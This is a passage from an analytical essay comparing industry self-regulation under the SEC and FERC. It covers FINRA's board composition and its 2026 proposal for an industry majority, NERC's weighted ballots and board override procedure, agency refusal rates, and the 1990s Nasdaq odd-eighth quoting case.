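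Moot proposes that FERC set broad goals and accept any standard that NERC explains rationally, much as courts accept reasonable decisions by agencies. He considers NERC slightly more accountable than FERC, because those who vote on NERC's standards have to live with them, and the voters include state governments and electricity customers as well as utilities.

FERC has less reason to defer to NERC than courts have to defer to agencies. As Moot acknowledges, one reason the Supreme Court has given for deferring to agencies is that they answer to an elected president. NERC does not answer to the president, and most of the people who would lose power in a blackout have no vote on its standards. If FERC accepted every rational proposal from NERC, it would give up much of the public judgment that makes those standards legitimate.

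## Who sits on the boards and who votes on the rules

FINRA's board decides which rules go to the SEC for approval. The firms FINRA regulates hold a minority of the board's seats, but in November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let the industry hold a majority. NERC's trustees, who are independent of the industry, decide which standards go to FERC, but a draft normally reaches them only after the industry has voted for it.

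### FINRA's governors

FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* give one seat on the board to the chief executive and ten to industry governors. Public governors fill the rest and must outnumber the industry governors.

Published counts of FINRA's public governors differ. In January 2026, FINRA (2026) described a "22-member" board but listed 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive, a total of 23. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, counted 13 public governors in an earlier critique, its *FINRA Governance Review*. The number can vary because the by-laws set a range of 16 to 25 for the whole board and let the board decide how many members are public. With 10 industry governors and the chief executive, the board must have at least 11 public governors and can have up to 14. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) accordingly gives the size of the board as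 22 to 25.

FINRA's member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors on its board. Small firms (up to 150 registered representatives) elect three, large firms (500 or more) elect three, and mid-size firms elect one. These seats date from the 2007 merger that created FINRA. Small firms make up about 89% of the membership, but with only three seats they cannot outvote the large firms.

The board appoints the other three industry governors. One comes from the trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange, one from an independent financial-planning firm or an insurance company, and one from a broker connected to an investment company, such as a mutual fund.

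A nominating committee of board members proposes candidates for all these seats. Someone the committee does not nominate can still run for an elected seat by collecting signatures from 3% of the firms that can vote for it, which is about 85 firms for a small-firm seat. The board appoints public governors only from the committee's candidates. Public governors must hold at least half the seats on the committee, and the chief executive cannot sit on it.

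The board therefore chooses its own public members. Neither investors nor the SEC has a vote, although SEC commissioners appoint the board that oversees auditors. The by-laws also define a public governor as someone with no industry ties. They do not require anyone to have represented investors or to answer to them.

The test of independence covers only the past year. An industry governor is someone who, now or in the past year, has been an officer, employee, controlling owner or non-independent director of a broker, or has worked for or advised an SRO. A former brokerage executive can become a public governor after a year if they no longer have a "material business relationship" with a broker or SRO. PIABA argued that FINRA's structure let the industry "exert substantial control" even when public governors had a majority of three.

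Governors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two in a row. The board cannot meet without at least half of its public governors, and it decides by a majority of those voting. On a board of 23, the 12 public governors can outvote the other 11 only if all 12 attend and agree.

### Who votes on FINRA's rules

FINRA's board can adopt an ordinary rule without asking the member firms. It may put a rule to them, but it only has to do so for changes to the by-laws. In June 2026, for example, the board approved four rule proposals from a programme to modernise the rulebook (FINRA, 2026).

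Firms also influence proposals before the board votes. FINRA has had 13 advisory committees that comment on proposed rules and five regional committees that report on industry trends. FINRA's *Special Notice* (2026) shows that the limits on industry membership vary. One committee must draw at least half its members from outside the industry. Another, which advises on trading outside the exchanges, allows market makers (dealers who continuously quote buying and selling prices) to fill up to half the seats, but that limit does not stop other brokers from filling the rest.

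These committees only advise. A public majority on the board can adopt a rule that most firms dislike and send it to the SEC, so the board's composition is the main internal limit on the industry's power.

### The proposal for an industry majority

On November 2, 2026, FINRA filed a proposal to reverse the public majority on its board, and the SEC issued notice of it on November 10. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) describes a smaller board of 13 to 20, on which industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. The chief executive would keep a separate seat.

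| | Current by-laws | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the board | 16 to 25; at least 22 with all ten industry seats filled | 13 to 20 |
| Larger group | Public governors | Industry governors, by one or two |
| Public share, leaving out the chief executive | 52.4% to 58.3% with all industry seats filled | 41.7% to 47.4% |
| Longest consecutive service | Usually six years | Nine years |
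| Nominating committee | Public governors hold at least half the seats | Industry majority allowed |

The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. The largest would have ten, nine and the chief executive. If everyone attended, the industry governors could win a vote alone only on a board with an odd number of members, where they would outnumber the public governors by two and hold a majority, such as 7 of 13. On a board with an even number, they would lead by one and hold exactly half the seats, such as 10 of 20, so they would need one more vote from the chief executive or a public governor.

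The proposal would also allow industry majorities on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees. The change to the nominating committee may matter most in the long run, because an industry with majorities on both that committee and the board could choose the public governors as well as its own. The audit committee would keep its public majority and a public chair.

FINRA argues that the new structure would make the board more efficient, include firms of more sizes and types, and use the industry's expertise better. It also argues that the original reason for a public majority no longer applies. In 1996, the SEC found that market makers on Nasdaq, the stock market that NASD then owned, had exercised undue influence over NASD's regulation. NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so FINRA no longer has to police its own market. In a fact sheet on the proposal, FINRA adds that professional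 staff decide on enforcement and independent bodies judge cases. It also points to its internal auditors and SEC oversight.

The sale of Nasdaq removed one conflict of interest but left the more basic one, because brokers would still lead the organisation that writes their rules and punishes them. FINRA's other safeguards protect enforcement better than rule-writing, since an independent hearing panel can apply a rule fairly but cannot strengthen a weak one. Adjudication is also not entirely separate from the board, because under the by-laws the nominating committee also proposes the members of the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's appeals body.

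Expertise is a stronger argument for an industry majority, since governors who know the business can spot rules that will not work. But the board already gets that expertise from ten industry governors and from advisory committees that comment on drafts, so an industry majority would mainly change who wins when brokers and public governors disagree. PIABA's critique predates the proposal, but its complaint about industry control would apply more strongly to the new board.

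FINRA also needs relief from the 1996 order. To settle that case, NASD made 14 binding commitments to the SEC, called undertakings, one of which required substantial public and non-industry representation in its governance. FINRA has said it is applying separately for relief from this undertaking, which covers its board and committees. It is not asking to end the undertaking that protects the independence of its internal auditors and the public majority on its audit committee.

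As of late November 2026, the SEC had not decided on the proposed by-laws. Its first deadline falls around the end of the year, but with every extension it could take until about July 2027. Rule filings are approved automatically if the SEC misses a deadline, but the request for relief from the undertaking is not, so the SEC would probably still have to decide on that request before the new board could take office.

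Member firms vote on changes to the by-laws, so the firms that would gain control can vote on whether they get it. Investors can only send comments to the SEC. If the SEC approves the change, it will affect every later FINRA rule, because the new board will choose which rules to propose.

### NERC's trustees and voters

NERC has to be independent of the industry it regulates while also giving that industry fair representation. It does both by letting the industry help elect its board but barring people with ties to regulated companies from serving on it. The Member Representatives Committee, which includes delegates from utilities, generators, electricity customers and governments, elects the independent trustees.

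The trustees must adopt a standard before NERC can file it with FERC, but by then other people have already drafted it and voted on it. In the papers for its mid-year board meeting, NERC (2026) asked the trustees to adopt three standards, covering physical security, monitoring inside computer networks, and the reporting of incidents at inverter-based generators.

A new standard begins with a request that explains its purpose and scope. After public comment, NERC's Standards Committee decides whether to proceed. If it does, it appoints a drafting team, which draws heavily on industry engineers. The team writes a draft, collects comments, arranges field tests if necessary, and revises the text. A "ballot body" then votes on it.

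NERC sorts voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, electricity marketers, large customers, small customers, government bodies and the Regional Entities. A ballot counts only if at least three-quarters of those who signed up for it respond. The draft passes if it wins two-thirds of the vote after NERC weights the segments, as FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2011) explains.

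Suppose 160 people sign up for a simplified ballot with four equally weighted segments, and 130 of them vote for or against. That is 81%, enough for a quorum.

| Segment | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Generators | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Electricity marketers | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| Large customers | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| All votes, unweighted | 88 | 42 | 67.7% |
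| Average of the four segments | | | 62.5% |

The draft would pass on a simple count, because 67.7% is just over two-thirds. The weighted vote is the average of the four percentages, 62.5%, so the draft fails. It would pass if seven of the 20 generators that voted against it had voted for it.

Weighting stops the largest group of companies from winning by numbers alone. In the example, one large customer's vote counts six times as much as a transmission owner's. This can give customers real influence if enough of them vote. NERC reduces the weight of any segment in which fewer than ten members vote.

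The two-thirds threshold also lets a little over a third of the weighted vote block a standard. Under the process FERC described in 2011, a single vote against a draft, with reasons, required another ballot. The drafting team first had to answer the objections, and it could revise the text. If the draft kept failing, the Standards Committee could end the process without the trustees ever considering it. Anyone who wanted to revive the draft had to start again with a new request.

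### When a ballot blocks a FERC directive

Voters could defeat a FERC directive, as they did with FAC-008, a standard on how companies calculate the capacity of their equipment. FERC ordered three changes to the standard in 2007, and a drafting team wrote a revision that covered all three. The revision won more than two-thirds of the first vote, but NERC had to hold a second because at least one voter had objected with comments. The revision failed the second vote because of objections to one of the ordered changes, which concerned identifying certain components that limit a facility's capacity. NERC started again, and the voters approved a new version without that change.

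FERC cited this case in its March 2010 order to NERC. It was concerned that a minority of voters could block a draft, and also that the process could produce a draft that did not address the directive, leaving voters with nothing adequate to approve.

NERC published three possible solutions for comment, and its staff then wrote a fourth, which became Section 321 of the Rules of Procedure. Section 321 gives the board power to act when the normal process does not satisfy a directive. The trustees must choose steps that involve the industry and other interested parties as much as possible within FERC's deadlines.

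If the trustees receive a draft that does not address the directive, they can send it back to the Standards Committee with instructions. If voters have rejected an adequate draft, the trustees can order a technical conference and then another ballot, which must take place within 45 days. In that ballot, votes against the draft without written comments count only towards the quorum. In the example above, if eight of the 14 marketers who voted against the draft gave no written comments, the marketers' share in favour would rise from 30% to 50% and the average to 67.5%, so the draft would pass.

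The trustees can consider a draft that wins 60% on the new ballot, even if it falls short of two-thirds, so a repeat of the original 62.5% would be enough. They must first ask for comments. They can then approve the draft if they find that it meets FERC's legal test, taking into account whether it is useful, practical, technically sound and worth its cost.

The trustees can also adopt a standard without a ballot. They can tell the Standards Committee to prepare a draft that complies with the directive, and if the committee fails, they can give the work to NERC's management. The public then has 45 days to comment. A standard that NERC adopts this way can still become binding if FERC approves it, but it cannot become an American National Standard, because that status requires an accredited consensus process.

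Section 321 also lets trustees who think a draft is wrong file it with FERC to comply with the directive, while recommending that it not take effect. This partly answers Kelliher and Moot's complaint that FERC could force NERC to propose a standard it does not believe in, because NERC can file the text without supporting it.

But this solution could lead to different standards on either side of the U.S.-Canada border, which power lines cross. NERC's rules, as of 2011, did not provide for sending a standard to Canadian authorities unless the trustees had approved it, so a standard that FERC approved over the trustees' opposition might have applied only in the United States.

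NERC expected to use the procedure rarely and suggested that FERC could help by issuing fewer directives. The trustees did not use it until 2024, but it may have affected earlier ballots, since voters who knew the trustees could bypass them had more reason to compromise.

The independent trustees can use the Section 321 procedure to overrule the industry on a standard only when a government authority, such as FERC, has ordered one. They cannot use it to adopt a stricter standard that FERC has not ordered.

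### The effort to speed up standards

In 2025, NERC's trustees also set up a task force to redesign the normal process and make it faster, because new risks to the grid were emerging faster than NERC could write standards for them. The task force surveyed interested parties in June and published its early ideas in July in NERC's *MSPPTF White Paper* (2025).

The trustees accepted the final recommendations at a February 2026 meeting in Savannah, Georgia, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Accepts MSPPTF Recommendations* (2026). Mitchell, chief of staff at MRO, one of the six Regional Entities, explains in *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase* that the changes affect how a standard begins, how NERC develops it and how the industry votes on it. NERC will decide twice a year which standards are most urgent. Mitchell adds in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation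 to Implementation* that two of the risks behind the reform are inverter-based generators and the connection of very large users of electricity.

Western states could comment through WIRAB, a regional advisory body that Congress allowed governors to request. WIRAB (2026) sent its advice to the trustees on February 5, shortly before they accepted the recommendations. It can also advise FERC, but it cannot veto NERC's decisions. By mid-2026, NERC was still putting the reform into practice, and any changes to its rules of procedure will need FERC's approval.

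Faster drafting would help when everyone agrees on what a standard should require. It would have done less to settle the dispute over inverter-based generators in 2024, when voters repeatedly rejected a finished draft. A shorter process may also favour large companies, which can assign engineers to review a draft at short notice. A small utility or a customer group may need more time, but FERC expects anyone with an objection to raise it while NERC is still drafting.

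### Where the industry's influence enters

Industry has power at different stages in the two organisations. At FINRA, firms have the most influence on the board, which decides what to send to the SEC. At NERC, companies have the most influence earlier, through the drafting teams and the ballots that determine which standards the trustees normally see. FINRA's board can today adopt a rule without the votes of the brokers who sit on it, while NERC's board usually cannot adopt a standard that the voters have rejected, even though it looks more independent and less open to capture than FINRA's.

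NERC's voters have different interests, which limits the power of any one group. A transmission owner may favour a rule whose costs fall on generators, and large customers may oppose the rule if it would raise their bills. Investors have no comparable vote at FINRA and depend on public governors they did not choose.

Each system can also stop a rule before any public official sees it, and an agency that wants the rule must then take the initiative. If FINRA's board gains an industry majority, investors will depend more on the SEC's willingness to act without a FINRA proposal.

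## How often the agencies refuse, return or order rules

The SEC formally refuses at most about 1% of SRO proposals, and it almost never rewrites an SRO's rule. FERC rarely sends a standard back, but it often approves one and orders NERC to improve it. Low refusal rates alone do not prove that review is weak, because the private bodies may fix or abandon poor proposals before an agency refuses them.

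### Refusals by the SEC

In 2024, 36 SROs filed 1,719 proposed rule changes, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*. The document estimates how much work the filings create and reports their outcomes only incidentally. Its outcome figures conflict, because the SEC uses one pair of numbers to calculate how many rules took effect and gives a different pair in the accompanying footnote. The SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2026), the official notice of the same estimates, contains the same discrepancy.

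| Outcome of the 1,719 filings | Figures in the calculation | Figures in the footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproved | 5 (0.3%) | 20 (1.2%) |
| Withdrawn | 590 (34.3%) | 274 (15.9%) |
| All others | 1,124 (65.4%) | 1,425 (82.9%) |
| Withdrawals for each disapproval | 118 | About 14 |

The figures in the notice's footnotes are based on 43 SROs, but the SEC counted 42, so they may be left over from an earlier year. Disapprovals are rare and withdrawals are far more common in either set of figures.

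These percentages understate how often the SEC refuses a rule that it has to judge, because many filings take effect immediately. The SEC does not report how many. In one stretch of its list for February 17 and 18, 2026, all four exchange filings were immediately effective, and one of them made only technical changes to Cboe's rulebook. FINRA uses the same route for much of its rulemaking.

Most filings are also routine. The SEC estimates that 137 of the 1,719 were novel or complex, and that an SRO needs 129 hours to prepare one of those, compared with 34 for an ordinary filing. If every filing the SEC disapproved had been novel or complex, it would have refused between 4% and 15% of that group. This range is an upper limit, but it measures the SEC's strictness more fairly than a rate that includes hundreds of fee changes.

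The 2024 figures combine FINRA with stock exchanges, clearing agencies (which make sure that both sides of a trade deliver) and the board that writes rules for municipal bonds. The best count for FINRA covers 2009 through 2011. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found one disapproval in that period. The article concludes that the SEC "almost never disapproves a rule" and that both sides understand its review to be deferential.

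### Withdrawals and missed deadlines

An SRO that expects its proposal to be refused can withdraw it first, so some withdrawals are in effect refusals. One such withdrawal led to a stricter rule. Brokers can ask FINRA's arbitrators to erase customer complaints from their public records, and in September 2020 FINRA proposed to restrict these requests. State regulators and lawyers for investors called the restrictions too weak, and FINRA withdrew the proposal in May 2021. The version it filed in July 2022 required a panel of three arbitrators to agree unanimously and gave state regulators a chance to oppose a request. The SEC approved it in April 2023. The record therefore contains one withdrawal, one approval and no refusal, although the public process had changed the rule considerably.

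Other withdrawals have nothing to do with the quality of a proposal. An exchange may withdraw a fee change near the end of the 60 days in which the SEC can suspend it, then refile it to start a new 60-day period. In September 2025, according to the SEC, NYSE Arca withdrew a proposal to list a Bitcoin and Ethereum fund from Truth Social, and three days later Cboe BZX withdrew one to list a Solana fund. The SEC had just approved general standards that let exchanges list many such funds without a separate filing, so the two exchanges probably withdrew because they no longer needed individual approval.

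The number of withdrawals is therefore only an upper limit on the number of hidden refusals. A better measure would count the proposals an SRO withdrew after the SEC objected, and compare each with what the SRO filed next.

Rules can also take effect because the SEC misses a deadline. On November 18, 2025, the SEC published a "Notice of Deemed Approval of Various Proposed Rule Changes". It covered filings from 14 SROs, according to *SEC deems approved rule changes from multiple exchanges*. The filings concerned options on commodity funds, a programme that offers small investors better prices, and colocation, in which trading firms pay to put their computers next to an exchange's own. Some of the changes had already taken effect in October.

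The SEC probably missed the deadlines because the federal government was shut down for six weeks, until November 12, and most SEC staff were on leave. The SEC can usually avoid automatic approval by opening proceedings, but it needs staff at work to do so. There is no sign in the 2025 cases that SROs timed their filings to exploit the shutdown.

### The SEC's little-used override

The SEC has seldom used its power under section 19(c) to rewrite an SRO's rules. The best-known uses date from 1975 to 1989, and most opened exchanges to more competition. The most ambitious came in 1988, when the SEC barred exchanges and NASD from listing companies that took voting rights away from existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1990 because it regulated how companies govern themselves, which Congress had left mainly to the states.

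The SEC then got much of what it wanted by persuasion. The major exchanges and NASD adopted similar voting-rights rules themselves, and the SEC approved them in 1994. A count of overrides would show only a failure followed by years of inactivity. This suggests that SEC officials influence SROs' rules more often than they use their formal power, and that the power has legal limits when the SEC reaches beyond the securities markets.

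### Taking back the Consolidated Audit Trail

In November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a large project that it had assigned to SROs. The project is a database that tracks orders for stocks and options across American markets, so that regulators can see who traded what and when. The SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012, two years after a sudden crash that officials had struggled to reconstruct. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to build and run the database together.

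The costs became a persistent problem. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in 2025 that they had "ballooned beyond belief". That July, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's approval of the SROs' formula for sharing the costs, partly because the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers.

In April 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on the database's purpose, funding, governance and security, and received hundreds of replies. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, an August letter to the committee of exchanges running the database, Atkins (2026) wrote that investors and market participants wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding the project. He said he had instructed SEC staff to draft a replacement for Rule 613, and that the transition would probably last until late 2027.

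The SEC issued the proposal on November 20. It would repeal Rule 613 and require brokers and SROs to report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or an organisation the SEC chooses. Congress would pay for the database through the SEC's budget, instead of industry fees. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the plan would cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million.

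The SEC would also write detailed technical rules itself. Most firms' clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, but clocks that record only manual orders and certain allocation reports could be off by up to one second. Firms would have to check the clocks before markets open and throughout the day, and keep the records for three years. The SEC proposes to write these rules after 14 years of experience with the project, although the usual argument for SROs is that an agency lacks the expertise to do so.

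The proposed takeover is weak evidence that the SEC will confront an unwilling private body, because the industry wants the takeover. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel among those that supported paying for the database with public money. SIFMA (2026), the main trade group for securities firms, backed direct SEC control and had suggested that FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that already runs the database, could continue to do so. The American Securities Association, a smaller trade group, also welcomed the proposal. It had called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and it spent $160,000 over two quarters on lobbying that covered the database among other issues.

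The proposal shows that an agency can take back a task from SROs, at least when it assigned the task by its own regulation and can move the work elsewhere. But Congress would have to provide the money every year, so SEC control would replace dependence on the industry with dependence on the federal budget. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, and brokers and exchanges must follow the current system in the meantime.

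### Audits of the SEC's oversight

Since 2010, federal law has required the GAO to report every three years on how well the SEC oversees FINRA. In its first report, in 2012, the GAO found that the SEC regularly reviewed FINRA's proposed rules but almost never examined FINRA's governance, including executive pay and openness. The GAO also found that neither the SEC nor FINRA had a formal process for checking whether existing rules worked.

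The SEC judges a proposed rule before anyone has tried it, relying mostly on FINRA's predictions. Unless it later compares those predictions with what happened, a mistaken approval can go unnoticed. A high approval rate would be less worrying if the SEC regularly reviewed old rules and had FINRA repeal the ones that failed.

Consultants whom the SEC had to hire under the same law reached similar conclusions in 2011. They found that SRO filings had grown in number and complexity, and that it was hard to ensure each one contained enough explanation for the public to comment. They also pointed out that the SEC would have to approve conflicting rules from two SROs if both rules complied with the Exchange Act. By 2013, the SEC had better electronic records and an internal dashboard for tracking the most important proposals.

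Later audits found some progress. In 2018, the GAO reported that inspections of FINRA's governance, an area the SEC had once neglected, had followed the SEC's internal guidance. The title of the GAO's December 2021 report was more critical, stating that the SEC "Could Take Further Actions to Help Achieve Its FINRA Oversight Goals". These reports are useful because auditors can see inspection files that the public cannot. But they mainly assess how the SEC organises its work, and an inspection that follows the guidance can still accept a rule that does too little for investors.

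### FERC approves and orders changes

FERC's record looks very different if orders to improve a standard count as partial refusals. In Order 693, FERC approved 27 of NERC's first 107 standards (25%) without ordering changes. It approved another 56 (52%) but directed NERC to revise them, and it postponed a decision on the remaining 24 (22%).

That first batch was unusual because utilities had written many of the standards when compliance was voluntary, and some lacked the precision that a binding rule needs. Still, the results show that FERC's staff read the standards closely enough to find specific faults in most of those FERC approved.

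Counting directives can exaggerate FERC's control, because FERC does not always insist on them. In November 2013, it withdrew 41 old directives on its own initiative. It concluded that some were out of date because other changes had dealt with the problem, and that others were redundant or only general guidance. The same order let NERC retire 34 requirements that did little for reliability.

Remands are rarer, but they can change rules that matter to the public. In April 2012, FERC remanded a planning standard that would have let utilities plan to cut off some customers if a single piece of equipment failed, provided they had first consulted interested parties. FERC found the exception too vague to enforce, with no technical limit on its use. NERC then proposed a stricter process and capped the demand a utility could plan to cut off at 75 megawatts, enough to supply tens of thousands of homes.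 FERC approved that version in October 2013. The remand meant that the industry did not decide entirely on its own how many households a utility may plan to leave without power, which is a public choice.

### The physical security standard

FERC can also get a standard quickly when it sets a short deadline. On April 16, 2013, gunmen fired on an electrical substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. Operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout. No standard required utilities to protect their most important substations from such an attack, and NERC did not propose one over the following months. In February 2014, press reports made the attack widely known, and several senators asked FERC to act.

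On March 7, 2014, FERC directed NERC to submit a standard within 90 days, and NERC filed one after 77 days. The standard required owners of the transmission grid to identify the sites whose loss could destabilise the grid or cause cascading failures, assess the threats to them, and adopt a security plan. An outside party had to review the choice of sites and the plan.

FERC took longer to review the draft than NERC had taken to write it. It approved the draft on November 20, 2014, but ordered NERC to remove the word "widespread." The draft covered sites whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, and FERC was concerned that owners could use the undefined word to leave out important sites. NERC deleted it, and FERC approved the revised version in July 2015. FERC also dropped its own proposal to let government authorities add sites to an owner's list after the industry objected. The companies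 still make the first judgment about which sites the standard covers, subject to outside review and audits.

In 2022, gunfire at substations in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers, and FERC ordered NERC to study whether the standard should protect more sites. NERC reported in 2023 that the evidence did not justify a wider scope. The standard addresses threats to the wider grid, and the loss of the North Carolina substations did not pose one.

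Recent standards have taken longer. In January 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for monitoring traffic inside utilities' computer networks, to detect intruders who have already got past the outer defences. FERC approved NERC's draft in June 2025, in Order No. 907, but found its coverage too narrow and gave NERC 12 months from the order's effective date to extend the monitoring to certain systems outside the protected network, including those that control who can enter a site or log in. NERC's trustees therefore considered a network monitoring standard, among others, in mid-2026.

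FERC also approved, in July 2025, the standard for inverter-based generators that NERC's board had pushed through after the industry voted it down.

| Standard | FERC's directive | NERC's filing | FERC's approval | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | March 7, 2014 | May 23, 2014 | November 20, 2014 | 8 months |
| Network monitoring | January 19, 2023 | June 24, 2024 | June 26, 2025 | 29 months |
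| Inverter-based generators | October 19, 2023 | November 4, 2024 | July 24, 2025 | 21 months |

In all three cases, FERC decided that the grid needed a rule and NERC wrote it. FERC's review took between six and twelve months each time, so NERC's drafting and ballots caused only part of the delay. These three standards were also high priorities for FERC, and the table leaves out risks that neither body thought to address.

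### Weak review or bargaining before a decision

An agency may rarely refuse rules because it bargains well or because it never looks closely. According to *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, when the SEC has concerns about a rule, FINRA usually agrees to more time and the two negotiate. But an extension does not prove that they bargained over the substance. FINRA agreed to one for its 2026 underwriting rule changes, and the SEC then approved them largely as proposed.

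An agency's approval rate is a poor guide to its formal power. In the futures industry, the SRO is the National Futures Association, which can put a rule into effect ten days after the Commodity Futures Trading Commission receives it, unless the commission decides to review it. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* summarises a study by Fischer (2015) that looked at ten years of these rules and found that nearly all took effect without the commission intervening. The SEC usually has to approve an important rule before it takes effect, yet it refuses rules almost as rarely. Fischer concluded that when an agency and an SRO talk in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency is really overseeing the SRO.

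FERC's disputes with NERC leave more public evidence. In 2013, NERC filed new standards for operating the grid in real time. That November, FERC proposed to remand most of them because they no longer clearly required operators to plan for and stay within all of the grid's operating limits. NERC asked FERC to wait, rewrote the standards and refiled them in March 2015, and FERC approved them that November. FERC never issued the remand, so a list of remands would omit this case, in which FERC's objections forced a major revision. The case is clear evidence of bargaining, and anyone could follow it because FERC published its objections before deciding.

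The clearest evidence of weak review comes from *Susquehanna International Group v. SEC*, a 2017 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Options Clearing Corporation, the SRO that clears all trades in options listed on American exchanges, wanted to raise $150 million from the exchanges that owned it and pay them dividends in return. Trading firms and rival exchanges argued that the dividends were too generous and that the firms and investors who paid the corporation's fees would bear the cost.

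The SEC approved the plan in 2016. The court found that the SEC had relied on the corporation's own analysis without checking it, including its analysis of whether the dividends were reasonable and how much money the corporation needed. The court held that "unquestioning reliance" on an SRO's defence of its plan did not meet the SEC's duty to judge the plan for itself. It sent the case back to the SEC but left the plan in place.

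The SEC then had to reexamine the plan, and in February 2019 it disapproved the plan because the corporation had not supplied enough evidence for the SEC to find that it complied with the Exchange Act. This makes it hard to attribute the original approval to successful bargaining. The SEC's membership had changed in the meantime, which may explain part of the reversal, and a plan that rival firms challenge in court is not typical. But most SRO rules never face such a challenge, so similar failures could easily go undetected.

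The SEC has since cited *Susquehanna* to warn SROs that they must support their proposals with evidence. The ruling has probably affected disputed proposals more than unopposed ones. For FINRA's 2026 underwriting changes, which no one opposed, the SEC still relied largely on FINRA's own reasoning.

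## Case histories of failure under supervision

The SEC and FERC can reject a bad rule only if the private body files it. In three of the costliest failures under their supervision, nobody enforced an existing rule or wrote a needed one. Nasdaq dealers kept trading costs artificially high, two investment frauds grew to billions of dollars, and Texas power plants froze in 2011 and 2021. Each time, the private body, the agency or both had clear warnings years before they acted.

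### Nasdaq's missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated its market makers. Market makers earn, and investors pay, the inside spread, which is the gap between the highest price any market maker offers for a stock (the bid) and the lowest price at which any will sell it (the ask). Prices normally moved in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as narrow as 12.5 cents.

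Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks of similar price and size on the New York and American exchanges (Eisenbeiss 2002). They found that dealers in 70 of the Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8. Without odd eighths, the spread could not fall below 25 cents, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250. With odd eighths, the loss could have been as low as $125.

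Trading volume and other ordinary influences on spreads did not explain the pattern. The two economists suspected that dealers had an implicit agreement, but they had no direct proof. The Los Angeles Times reported the findings on May 26, 1994, in *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms*. In the article, NASD's chief operating officer, Richard Ketchum, called the study "irresponsible" and "slanderous" and argued that dealers needed wide spreads because many Nasdaq stocks were volatile and thinly traded.

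*Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths the next day, and that spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Virtually all the dealers in Microsoft switched together, and so did those in Apple. Publicity may not have been the only cause, because an NASD executive had urged market makers to narrow their spreads at a meeting on May 24. But a fall in dealers' costs could hardly explain such a large drop in spreads overnight.

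The SEC then investigated for 18 months and reviewed thousands of hours of taped calls between traders. Its report, SEC (1996), describes a convention under which dealers whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart quoted only in quarters of a dollar. Quotes for more than 80% of American stocks on Nasdaq's main market followed it. Dealers who broke the convention got harassing phone calls, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them.

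The best evidence against an innocent explanation was that the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what the public paid.

Some economists, including the Financial Economists Roundtable, still doubted that hundreds of competing dealers could sustain an arrangement to keep spreads wide. One study of stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the two exchanges had found that spreads fell most for those that dealers had quoted in even eighths. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, re-examined the moves and attributed the whole difference to 21 thinly traded stocks with very wide spreads.

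The *Journal of Financial Economics* rejected Benston's paper. NASD had hired him in 1995 to review the original research, although he wrote that it did not pay for this paper. He accepted that the taped calls showed some traders apparently trying to fix prices. The dealers settled a class-action lawsuit for $925 million. How much the convention cost investors remains debatable, but NASD had reason to investigate even if the dealers' efforts failed.

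### What NASD and the SEC failed to do

NASD knew about the convention by 1990. At a Trading Committee meeting that June, one member described keeping spreads wide as an "ethic", and two others said that dealers who narrowed a spread would get phone calls about it. NASD's lawyers and market surveillance staff attended. The committee decided to leave the matter to a traders' association.

In June 1992, a senior NASD executive told the organisation's management that dealers were pressuring anyone who narrowed a spread. He recommended protecting those who competed on price, but NASD did not investigate. When Christie and Schultz published their findings two years later, NASD sponsored research to discredit them.

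The SEC attributed these failures partly to the power of market makers inside NASD, who dominated the committee that proposed trading rules. District committees of industry members decided which disciplinary cases to bring, judged them, and approved or rejected new firms.

NASD did enforce its rules against firms that the market makers disliked. These firms used an automatic system for small orders, which forced market makers to trade at their posted prices even when those prices were out of date. NASD singled these firms out for special examinations and delayed applications from others that seemed likely to trade the same way.

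NASD was much more lenient with market makers who refused to honour their own prices. From 1991 through 1994, it brought only six formal cases for this against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest brokers. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned. NASD had the staff to pursue the dealers' rivals, so a staff shortage cannot fully explain this record, which looks more like regulatory capture.

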